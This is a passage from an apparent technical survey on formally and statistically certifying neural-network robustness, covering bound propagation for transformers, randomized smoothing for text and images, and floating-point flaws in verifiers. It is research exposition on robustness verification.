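Bonaert and colleagues instead represented the possible values as a zonotope. They wrote each unit as a centre plus multiples of shared noise terms, each between −1 and 1. An interval keeps only the total size of these terms, while a zonotope also keeps track of which units share them. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, x₁ = 1 + 0.4e₁ and x₂ = 0.5 + 0.4e₂. Their sum is 1.5 + 0.4e₁ + 0.4e₂ and their difference is 0.5 + 0.4e₁ − 0.4e₂. Adding the sum and difference gives 2 + 0.8e₁, because the e₂ terms cancel.

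Affine layers are exact for the same reason. A product of two such expressions contains products of noise terms, which the verifier replaces with a new noise term that covers their range. In the example where both planes failed, q = e and k = −e, so the product is −e². Since e² lies between 0 and 1, the verifier can write the product as −½ + ½e′, where e′ is a new noise term. This gives an upper limit of 0, which is exact.

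Zonotopes can take a lot of memory because every nonlinear operation adds noise terms. A deep network accumulates thousands of them unless the verifier merges some, which loses precision. Bonaert and colleagues introduced the multi-norm zonotope, which can also limit the combined size of a group of noise terms. This lets it represent a round ball around a word's embedding, whereas a box enclosing the ball would also include points outside it.

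### Why products are harder than softmax

In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) traces the difficulty of verifying attention to the product of queries and keys rather than to the softmax, its apparent cause. He studies one head at one position and asks how far its output can move in a chosen direction.

If the query is fixed, each score depends on only one token, and an efficient algorithm finds the exact worst case for boxes, ellipsoids and lists of candidates. If the query and a key both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. Once a score can move by an amount between about 1 and 2, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a bound within 1/200 of the output's range for every such head, unless P = NP.

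Lists of substitutes turn out to be easy even when the query varies. To test whether the head's output can reach some level λ, the verifier rearranges the weighted average into a sum:

Σ exp(sⱼ)(vⱼ − λ) ≥ 0.

Each position contributes one term, so the worst substitute at one position does not depend on the words chosen at the others. Suppose one position has a fixed score of 0 and value of 4, and another can hold either a word with score 0 and value 10 or a word with score 1 and value 9. At λ = 7.5, the two words contribute 2.5 and 4.08, and the fixed position contributes −3.5. The second word makes the sum positive, so the output can exceed 7.5. At λ = 8, the best total is −1.28, so the output cannot reach 8. A search over λ finds the exact maximum, 7.66, which comes from the second word because its higher score gives it enough extra attention to outweigh its smaller value.

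If the query can also change, the verifier repeats the search for each candidate query. For 20 positions with ten candidates each, it evaluates a few thousand scores instead of checking 10²⁰ texts. But this works only for single heads in the first layer. After that layer, each position's vector depends on all the words, so it no longer comes from a short list of candidates.

#### Conic certificates for GPT-2

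When the query varies over a continuous region, Ataei uses conic programming, a form of convex optimisation. The method introduces a new variable for every product of two unknowns and collects these variables in a matrix. For any actual input, this matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that multiplying it on both sides by the same vector never gives a negative number. The method requires this property to keep the products consistent with each other, and adds a further constraint to describe the exponentials. The gap between the resulting bound and the true worst case then shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius.

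Ataei tested it on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a pretrained language model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. The vector of every token in the context could move by a fraction of its length. The table gives the median gap for a five-token context as a multiple of the output's actual range.

| Largest change | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
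| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

Interval bounds are useless at every radius. Linear bounds are good for tiny changes, but for changes of 1% their error is about twice the output's range. More optimisation does not help, as up to 500 iterations of α-CROWN changed the median comparison with the conic method by less than 0.1%.

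The conic method is more precise but much slower. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head and α-CROWN up to 0.7 seconds, while the conic method took a median of 22 seconds for five tokens, 115 for nine and 382 for thirteen. At 22 seconds per head, bounding one output direction at one position in each of the 144 heads would take almost an hour. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's raw answer was too low in 230 of 60,154 cases, falling below an output that the head could reach. Ataei therefore adds a correction that keeps the bound valid when the solver is inaccurate.

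The perturbations are small compared with replacing a word. Two vectors of equal length that differ by 1% of that length have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, and the embeddings of different words are rarely that similar. Even with 1% perturbations, the certified upper bound on the attention weight of at least one position was typically about 14 times the lower bound.

### Normalisation and depth

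A prediction depends on many heads and on the layers between them, so bounding one head does little to bound the prediction. Layer normalisation is one of the hardest steps to bound. It subtracts the mean of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Subtracting the mean is affine, but the division combines squares, a square root and a quotient, all of which depend on the same coordinates.

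Bounding the squares one at a time gives a very loose bound. If a token's vector can move by a total distance ρ, any single coordinate could account for nearly all of that movement, but they cannot all do so together. A coordinate-by-coordinate method still adds up the separate worst cases. For the part of the variance that is quadratic in the change, Ataei calculates that this method overestimates the maximum by a factor of 767 in GPT-2 small.

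Many experiments avoid bounding full layer normalisation. The eight standard transformers that Liu and colleagues verified subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Ataei perturbs GPT-2's tokens after normalisation, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use one-block image models without layer normalisation. Readers who go by the model names may therefore overestimate what these results show about unmodified transformers.

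Ataei also separated the output of a whole GPT-2 block into its linear part, which linear bounds can represent exactly, and the curved remainder. He used the curvature of each operation to predict how much a method that bounds one operation at a time would overestimate the largest remainder. Over 132 cases, the median predicted overestimate was a factor of 140 and the highest was 722. A factor of about 11 comes from adding separate worst cases that point in different directions. The rest comes from ignoring cancellation between terms of opposite sign and from multiplying maxima that do not occur together. In the 96 cases with the smallest perturbations, CROWN's actual bound was 1.26 to 2.34 times as large as the predicted one. The remainder is tiny for very small perturbations, so an error of this size may not matter there. But the remainder grows with the square of the radius, and a second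 block would have to start from the first block's inflated bounds.

### Pretrained models

Certified training could make these bounds tighter, as it does for image classifiers. But image researchers usually train certifiable networks from random weights, while text models normally start from pretrained weights. BERT, for example, first learned to predict missing words in a large collection of text, and this pretraining did not penalize loose intervals. Changing the weights enough to tighten the intervals could remove much of what the model learned, and repeating the pretraining with interval bounds would multiply the computation required by the stage that already needs the most.

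In 2022, researchers reported that IBP gave no usable certificate for BERT. This may be because interval bounds are too loose for a model with so many attention heads. In the GPT-2 measurements, the interval bound for a single head already overestimates by 6 to 19 times the output's range, and the standard BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads. A learned map like that of Jia and colleagues would not be enough, because a map at the input cannot tighten the intervals of all the later layers.

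As of 2026, linear bounds can now give certificates for small models such as TinyBERT, which has a third of BERT's layers, in under five minutes on average. Each certificate covers changes to only one word at a time, within a ball around its embedding. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words, and suggest using BuFFeT inside a pipeline that encloses real rewordings in a box. None of the three methods from 2026 gives an end-to-end certificate against synonym swaps for BERT itself or GPT-2.

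| Method | Model | What may change | Result | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuFFeT, gradient search | TinyBERT, 4 layers | One word's embedding | Radius up to about 2.7 times the 2020 method's | 175 to 281 s |
| Vertex-Softmax with CROWN | Image transformer, 1 block, width 32 | Every pixel, by 0.02 | 14.0% of Fashion-MNIST images certified | 1.1 s (measured on MNIST) |
| Conic certificate | GPT-2 small, single heads | Five token vectors, each by 0.1% | Gap of 0.9% of the output's range | 22 s |

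Ataei proposes that developers could add the quantity that controls his certificate's error to the loss when adapting a pretrained model. This is possible because the quantity has an explicit formula and is differentiable almost everywhere. He has not tested how much this would reduce accuracy.

### Vision transformers

Image transformers help separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of text. They cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so they have the attention layers of a text model but a simple box of pixel values as input. If text were the main obstacle to certification, they should be about as easy to certify as convolutional networks.

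They are much harder, as the undecided cases in the 2026 verification competition showed. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report similar difficulty with networks that have a single attention block:

| Network | Epsilon | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
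| Fashion-MNIST, full block | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, full block | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

The MNIST rows give shares of the correctly classified images, and the last two rows give shares of all images. Solving the softmax exactly makes a big difference with two classes. With ten digits, 13% of the images are certified at an epsilon of 0.02. The IBP-trained convolutional network of 2018 certified 92% of the MNIST test set at an epsilon fifteen times as large.

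The exact softmax calculation takes a negligible share of Vertex-Softmax's running time. In a full block, which adds a residual connection and a feed-forward network, computing the bounds that feed into this calculation takes about a second per image, compared with a tenth of a second for CROWN alone. On smaller attention blocks, where those bounds are simpler, the whole method took less than 0.1 seconds. In two tests of 24 cases each, Vertex-Softmax certified more cases than a branch-and-bound search with a limit of ten minutes per case. However, on a block with a residual connection at an epsilon of 0.03, α-CROWN certified 41.0% and Vertex-Softmax 33.7%.

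Of the three MNIST attention networks that Wei and colleagues tested, the largest had the highest clean accuracy, 99%, but the lowest certified share. At 6/256, their best bound certified 11.6% of images for the largest network and 76.4% for the smallest, whose clean accuracy was 89.2%.

Part of the contrast with convolutional networks comes from training, since Wei and colleagues trained theirs on adversarial attacks rather than for certification. A result on text suggests that training matters a great deal. With interval training on SNLI, Jia and colleagues' shallow attention model had almost the same certified accuracy as their model without attention. Attention therefore does not prevent certification if a network uses it once and is trained for tight bounds.

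Much of the gap between images and text therefore seems to come from stacked attention layers and the lack of certified training, both of which would also cause problems on images. Text adds awkward input regions and a reliance on pretrained models. The experiments differ in training, depth and perturbation all at once, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much each cause contributes.

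### Generating text

Everything so far concerns classifiers, which make one decision. A language model such as GPT-2 generates text one token at a time and uses each token as input for the next. If a change to the prompt alters one output token, the model computes every later token from a different text.

The strictest specification requires the output to stay identical. If the model always picks the token with the largest logit, the verifier first proves that the first output token is the same for every prompt in the perturbation set. It can then treat that token as fixed and prove the same for the second, and so on. The errors of one proof don't carry over into the next, but the verifier has to bound far more margins than it would for a classifier. A digit classifier requires nine positive margins, while a 20-token answer from GPT-2, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, requires about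 a million.

A single near-tie is enough to stop the chain. The verifier would then have to follow both continuations, and two possible tokens at each of 20 steps lead to about a million texts. Most of those texts may be acceptable, since an answer that begins with "Certainly" is no worse than one that begins with "Of course". But a specification that allows harmless rewording needs a mathematical definition of "harmless", which margins between tokens don't provide.

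Models often choose tokens at random according to the softmax probabilities, so a guarantee of "the same output" has to be about those probabilities. Ataei proves that any softmax distribution changes by at most D/4 in total variation, the largest possible change in the probability of any event, if no difference between two logits changes by more than D. With D = 0.1, one token's distribution shifts by at most 2.5 percentage points, and over 20 tokens the shifts add up to at most 50 points. Even this weak guarantee requires changes in the logit differences to stay within D after every text the model might have written up to that point.

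Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi describe how research on large language models has moved to other kinds of guarantee. Some methods certify a filter around the model, such as one that deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains. Others give statistical guarantees over a distribution of prompts, or monitor the model's actions while it runs. None of these methods bounds the transformer's own computation over every input in a perturbation set.

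## Certifying by random sampling

Bounds on a pretrained transformer such as BERT are too loose to be useful because their error grows from one attention layer to the next. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using only the network's outputs. It runs the network on many random variants of an input, predicts the most common class, and derives a guarantee from the size of the majority. Researchers first used it on images and later adapted it to text.

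### Voting over noisy images

The standard version for images comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It starts with any classifier f and adds Gaussian noise to the image, which means a separate random number for every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g predicts the class that f is most likely to give such a noisy copy. Suppose f picks the leading class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B. Then g's prediction stays the same for every image closer to the original than

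R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies, for example 1.28 for p = 0.9. Replacing p_B with its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, gives a simpler and slightly more cautious formula, R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 for p_A = 0.99. The distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), so the perturbation set is a ball instead of the box used for images so far.

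The formula comes from the most fragile classifier possible for a given vote share. Cohen and colleagues show that, with two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. If it gives the leading class a share p_A, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. Moving the image towards the boundary lowers the share, which reaches one half at the boundary. Every other classifier with the same share keeps its majority for at least that distance.

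The proof uses only the vote shares, so f can be a network of any size and design, or a program that is not a network. The formula also gives the largest change that can be certified from the vote shares alone, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same shares has its majority flip.

#### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute the exact vote shares of a neural network, so the certificate relies on a sample. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class, then count its votes among 100,000 new copies. They use the count to calculate a lower limit on the true share that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 95,000 copies vote for the class, this limit is about 94.8%. The program puts the limit into the formula if it is above one half and abstains otherwise.

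The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower limit stays just below 1 and the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies the cap is about 2.5σ, so a hundred times as much computation raises the cap by only about half.

Certifying larger changes therefore usually requires more noise, and the classifier has to recognise images through that noise. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves the image a distance of about 194, although the certified radius is only 1 or 2. Clean training images contain nothing like this, so Cohen and colleagues add the same noise to them during training. Larger photographs remain recognisable under more noise because neighbouring pixels carry overlapping information.

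### Results on ImageNet

The table gives the 2019 results for a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on 500 full-size ImageNet photographs. Each row uses the noise level that worked best for its radius.

| Radius | Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

A radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel value from black to white, or 1,000 values by 8 grey levels each. The box with an epsilon of 1/255 lets all 150,528 values change by 1/255, which moves the image by up to 1.52. The ball of radius 2.0 contains that whole box, so at least 19% of the photographs are also certified at this epsilon. The best interval-based training in the earlier section reached 14.12% at the same epsilon, on images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The resolutions differ, but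 smoothing performs well even on a perturbation set that does not suit it.

Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the program abstained on 12% of the images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

More recent systems avoid training a classifier on noise. They first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and then give the result to an ordinary classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests this on ImageNet with BEiT-large, a pretrained transformer that classifies 88.6% of clean photographs correctly. The version with the best clean accuracy scored 70%, 60% and 48% at three noise levels, so noise still lowers accuracy even with a better classifier. One reason is that the denoiser makes mistakes, which give the classifier images unlike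 those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that this hurts most at larger radii. Training the classifier to handle such errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the many noisy runs with a formula for how noise spreads through the network, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The formula treats most of the network as linear around the image and the logits as normally distributed. The method then calculates a confidence limit from samples of the resulting approximation. That limit accounts for random sampling error but not for error in the approximation, which is a concern because the linear step is meant for small noise. The certificates therefore depend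 on an extra assumption that ordinary smoothing does not need.

### Random synonyms

Text methods can't add a small random number to a word, so they use other kinds of randomness. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces every word with one chosen at random from a list of related words. The attacker may swap any word for a synonym from a known substitution set.

The guarantee depends on how much the random lists overlap. If 90% of the list for "good" also appears in the list for "nice", the two words lead to the same random replacements 90% of the time, and the attacker's swap can affect only the remaining 10%. For several swaps the overlaps multiply. Three swaps with an overlap of 0.9 each can change any class's vote share by at most

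1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

The leading class could lose that much while its rival gains as much, so the certificate requires a lead of more than 0.542. Ye and colleagues use 5,000 random texts and allow a 1% chance of error, which adds 0.046 to the required lead in a two-class task.

Such a certificate can hold even when every word in a review may change, because of how the lists are built. Each word's list contains the 100 nearest words connected to it by a chain of synonyms. If a connected group has fewer than 100 words, they all share the same list, so swapping one for another has no effect on the votes. Only swaps within larger groups reduce the lead.

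The length of the lists sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. With a convolutional network on IMDB film reviews, the results were:

| Words per list | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

With the same synonyms, the interval training of Jia and colleagues reached 79.74%. Smoothing's lead of 1.4 points is about 18 of the 1,250 test reviews, so smoothing alone made little difference for this network. Its main advantage was that it also worked with BERT, for which certified accuracy rose to 87.35%. Without smoothing, BERT classified only 20.1% of reviews correctly under attack.

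### Masking words

SAFER requires the defender to know the attacker's synonyms. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents RanMASK, which certifies against an attacker who can replace a few words with anything, including misspellings. RanMASK replaces most of the words, chosen at random, with a placeholder and classifies what remains. BERT is well suited to this because it was pretrained to predict missing words.

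If the random choice hides every word that the attacker changed, the original and the altered text look identical to the network, and so does its vote. Only maskings that leave a changed word visible can vote differently. For a text of n words of which k stay visible, changing d words can therefore shift a vote share by at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words out of n.

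In a text of 20 words with 4 left visible, there are 4,845 ways to choose the visible words. If the attacker changes two words, 3,060 of these choices avoid both, so Δ is 0.368. If the attacker changes three, 2,380 choices avoid them all, so Δ is 0.509. If sampling establishes a share of at least 0.90 in a task with two classes, the share is still at least 0.532 after two changes, which is a majority. After three changes it could be as low as 0.391, so the certificate covers two changed words but not three.

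A larger majority would not help with the third word, because even a unanimous vote could fall to 0.491. The only remedy is to hide more of the text. The table gives the vote share the leading class needs.

| Words visible out of 20 | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.700 | 0.868 | impossible |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.784 | 0.904 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.695 | 0.784 |

But a network that sees only two words of a sentence will often misjudge it. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that RanMASK's accuracy on the AG News topics fell from 96.2% to 91.1% as the share of hidden words rose from 40% to 90%, while the median number of certified words rose from one to five.

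#### A tighter bound that needs an estimate

Zeng and colleagues certify over half the AG News texts against changes to any five words, and over half the SST-2 sentences against changes to any two. These results depend on tightening the bound to βΔ, where β is the leading class's share of the votes among the maskings that show at least one changed word. The tighter bound holds because some of these maskings already produced votes for another class, so the attacker gains nothing from them.

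The inequality is correct, but β depends on which words the attacker changes. A sound certificate must use the highest β over all possible choices of words. Zeng and colleagues estimate β by sampling, and *MaskPure*, whose procedure is modelled on theirs, sets β equal to the overall vote share.

That shortcut can fail. Suppose the text again has 20 words with 4 visible, and the leading class has a share of 0.85. With β = 0.85, the share after two changes is at least 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.368 = 0.537, so the text appears robust. But suppose two words express the sentiment, and the network is always right when either of them is visible, so β is 1 for those two words. An attacker who replaces both could win every vote in which one of them appears, which would leave a share of 0.482 and change the prediction. This case is plausible because attackers look for such words. Setting β to 1 removes the problem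 and gives the plain bound of the previous paragraphs.

### Deleting words

A masking certificate covers only texts of the original length, so it does not apply if even one word is inserted. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) deletes words at random instead of masking them. If the deletions remove every edited word, the original and altered texts can still end up identical, even when they started at different lengths. The resulting certificate covers any mix of word insertions, deletions and substitutions.

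If each word disappears with probability q, and the leading class is ahead of its nearest rival by a proven margin m, the prediction withstands r edits as long as

qʳ ≥ 1 − m/2.

With q = 0.9 and a lead of 0.9, this gives five edits. A unanimous vote gives six, the maximum for any text at this deletion rate. The maximum is three edits at a rate of 0.8 and thirteen at 0.95.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer similar to BERT, on texts with random deletions. They used 1,000 samples per text to make a prediction and 4,000 to certify it with 95% confidence.

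| Task | Average words | Deletion rate | Accuracy without smoothing | Accuracy with smoothing | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 38 | 80% | 94.84% | 93.33% | 2 |
| IMDB reviews | 231 | 90% | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 |
| SpamAssassin emails | 228 | 90% | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 |
| LUN unreliable news | 270 | 90% | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 |
| SatNews unreliable news | 385 | 95% | 94.22% | 92.07% | 8 |

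Removing 90% of the words hardly affects spam detection, because spam repeats its signals throughout the text. Sentiment classification of film reviews suffers more, and Huang, Marchant and colleagues suggest that this is because a single word such as "not" can decide the sentiment.

The AG News result compares well with the Lipschitz method described earlier, which certified 38.80% of texts against one character edit. A character edit changes at most two words, even if it adds or removes a space, so a certificate for two word edits covers it. At least half the texts have such a certificate, so even if these include every misclassified text, over 43% of all texts are both correctly classified and certified. The smoothed transformer is also far more accurate than the small convolutional network used for the Lipschitz result.

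#### Adapting the deletion rate

For spam and LUN news, the median of six edits is the maximum that a 90% deletion rate allows. Those texts could evidently tolerate a higher rate, but it would leave too few words in the short ones. *AdaptDel* therefore varies the rate with length. It keeps about the same number of words from every text above a minimum length, so if a 230-word email loses 90% of its words, a 460-word email loses 95%.

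This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. The algorithm computes the lowest possible vote share for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that totals r edits. It raises r until some combination could change the prediction.

The experiments used RoBERTa and the same sample sizes as *CERT-ED*, on SpamAssassin, IMDB, LUN and five-star ratings from Yelp. Compared with the fixed-rate methods, the mean certified radius grew by more than 50% on average, and clean accuracy fell by at most two points. *AdaptDel* also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In the *CERT-ED* results, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only between four and five more edits.

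### A certificate for ChatGPT?

Because smoothing needs only the model's answers, it could in principle certify a commercial language model through its public interface. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) try this with ChatGPT-3.5 in *CluCERT*. A language model first shortens the input to its most important words. The program then replaces random words with synonyms to produce 1,000 variants and groups them by meaning. It keeps only the largest group and takes a vote over ChatGPT's answers to those variants.

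The table gives the reported average number of changed words certified by each method, over 2,000 examples per task. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. SelfDenoise is an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in the masked words.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| SelfDenoise | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

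These radii depend on a factor γ, which multiplies Δ as β does. Wang and colleagues call it semantic recovery stability and define it in their proof as the worst case over all texts and maskings. The inequality would hold with that definition. But they cannot compute the worst case, so they replace γ with the vote share, assuming that the vote is roughly independent of whether a changed word is visible. That assumption fails in the example of the two sentiment words. So γ is an estimate, and meeting the condition that the program checks does not guarantee the theorem's conclusion.

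Other steps weaken the guarantee further. The proof requires two texts to produce the same variant whenever all the words that differ between them are randomly replaced. That holds if each replacement depends only on the other words, but CluCERT picks a synonym of the word it replaces, so a changed word can lead to a different synonym. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where one edit could alter which words the language model keeps. Finally, the theorem that grouping enlarges the radius assumes what is in question, that grouping raises the leading class's share.

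The reported radii are therefore best read as estimates of robustness rather than certificates. CluCERT still seems useful as a practical defence. In tests with Vicuna, an open language model, one standard attack succeeded on 29.8% of AG News texts with CluCERT and 47.1% with RanMASK.

### Sampling compared with bounds

Unlike a bound-propagation certificate, a smoothing certificate can be wrong because of an unlucky sample. At 99.9% confidence, up to 10 out of 10,000 certificates could be invalid on average. At the 95% confidence common for text, up to 380 certificates could be invalid on average for the 7,600 AG News test texts. Cohen and colleagues found that their certified accuracy barely depended on the confidence level, so there is little reason to settle for 95% when a single wrong certificate matters.

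Unlike bound propagation, smoothing also certifies the majority vote rather than the network itself, so the original network may still fail on an input that has a certificate. Users get the protection only if they deploy the vote. Even then, the theorem applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many samples. An attacker who stays inside the radius can push the vote shares so close to a tie that a program with a limited sample abstains.

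The vote typically takes 100 to 1,000 model calls per prediction, and a certificate takes thousands more. A network with certified training runs once per prediction, and an interval certificate adds about two more passes. The extra calls take seconds for a small image classifier, but a thousand calls per question to a commercial language model would rarely be affordable.

Accuracy falls as the noise grows, because noise that hides the attacker's changes also hides part of the input. Certified training also lowers accuracy, and on text it has done so more than random sampling. Interval training lowered the convolutional IMDB classifier's accuracy by eight points, while random deletion lowered RoBERTa's by about five points on IMDB and less on the other tasks.

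Bound propagation is the better choice for a small or medium-sized network when the perturbation set is a box, the application needs fast answers, or the claim has to be about the network itself. For a large pretrained classifier, smoothing is currently the only method that gives useful certificates against word changes. Random synonym substitution is suited to defending against an attacker limited to a known list, and masking to defending against one who may replace a few words with anything. Deletion is necessary if the attacker can also add or remove words. Smoothing still works if the model is available only through an interface, but the user cannot train the model on noisy inputs and should expect small radii. In that case, it is better to use plain masking with β set to 1 and accept a smaller radius than to rely on an estimated β.

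## Judging what a certificate establishes

The convolutional network that Jia and colleagues trained on IMDB film reviews has a certified accuracy of 74.2%. Before relying on such a figure, a reader needs to know whether the proof applies to the program that will run, which inputs are counted in the figure, and whether the permitted changes include the ones that matter in use.

### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

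The proofs in the earlier sections treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, so adding 1 to 2²⁴ and then subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Double precision, which uses 64 bits, has the same problem at 2⁵³.

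A computed sum can depend on the order of the additions, and a logit is the result of many long sums. The order varies with the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs the program handles at once. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore distinguish the theoretical network, which the proof describes, from the deployed network, which people use. A verifier can be sound for the theoretical network and still certify something false about the deployed one.

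Rounding errors can invalidate a certificate only if they are larger than the slack in the proof. Complete verifiers can leave almost no slack, because they certify a prediction whenever the smallest margin is above zero, however slightly.

#### An attack on a complete verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this weakness against MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Their attack has three steps:

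- Darken an image until MIPVerify only just certifies it.
- Use the verifier to find the image in the box with the smallest margin. In real arithmetic this margin is positive but very close to zero.
- Make random changes to the pixels of that image, about 0.0000002 at a time, and keep those that lower the computed margin. If rounding errors push it below zero, the attack has succeeded.

The result is an image inside a box that the program misclassifies, although the verifier has "proved" that the box contains no such image. Jia and Rinard tried 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10, each with five ways of computing a convolution. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. A fast convolution algorithm with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of the successes.

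Over-approximation gives some protection. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose for such close cases. This protection fails if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network that CROWN certified even though it misclassified an input in the box under all five implementations.

No fixed allowance for rounding error is large enough for every network, because a network's designer can make its rounding errors as large as they like. Proving robustness at an epsilon of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 therefore does not guarantee that the claim is true.

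#### Networks that behave differently on another machine

Szász and colleagues built networks that classify correctly on one machine and get nearly everything wrong on another. Each contains a neuron that computes a sum of constants such as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes out as 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The rest of the network uses this value as a switch. On MNIST, the network's accuracy was 98.11% in one format and 0.11% in the other. In another version, the switch depends on the order of addition. In PyTorch on a GPU, that version scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

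One study tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on 100 images. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would have certified none of the images. All ten configurations caught the easiest of three switches based on order, but missed the hardest one and the switch based on precision. Missing the precision-based switch is more worrying, because the hardest order-based switch never triggered in any of the eight environments tested.

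These attacks require control over the weights, so they matter to someone who verifies a downloaded network and much less to a company that verifies one it trained itself. Szász and colleagues also prove that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the verifier repeats the network's additions in the same order, with the same precision and rounding. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can change from run to run.

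#### False certificates from a verified certifier

Proving that a verifier's code is correct can make the verifier more trustworthy. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) used Dafny, a tool for proving programs correct, to verify a certifier for fully connected ReLU networks. Like the Lipschitz method for text edits, their certifier computes a constant L for the whole network and certifies a prediction if the margin is greater than Lε. It calculates in exact fractions, so it never rounds.

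In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) nevertheless found false certificates from this program, whose correctness proof assumes that the network, too, runs in real arithmetic. For the three image networks on which Tobler and colleagues had tested the program, the failures occurred only at tiny radii, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, 0.141 to 0.3 in Euclidean distance, a search among ordinary 8-bit images refuted no certificates.

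He then changed the MNIST network by adding a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling the effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic this makes almost no difference. But single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so a hidden value of 0.3 effectively becomes 0.3125, and the sums in the output layer add more rounding error. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, the search found an image within the radius that the program classified differently. The same change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued. Both counts could be higher, since the search may have missed some.

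Murray's new certifier requires the margin to exceed Lε plus a limit on the rounding error anywhere in the ball. It certifies nothing at the usual radii for the altered networks. For the unaltered ones, the certified accuracies were:

| Network | Real arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | Allowing for rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
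| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

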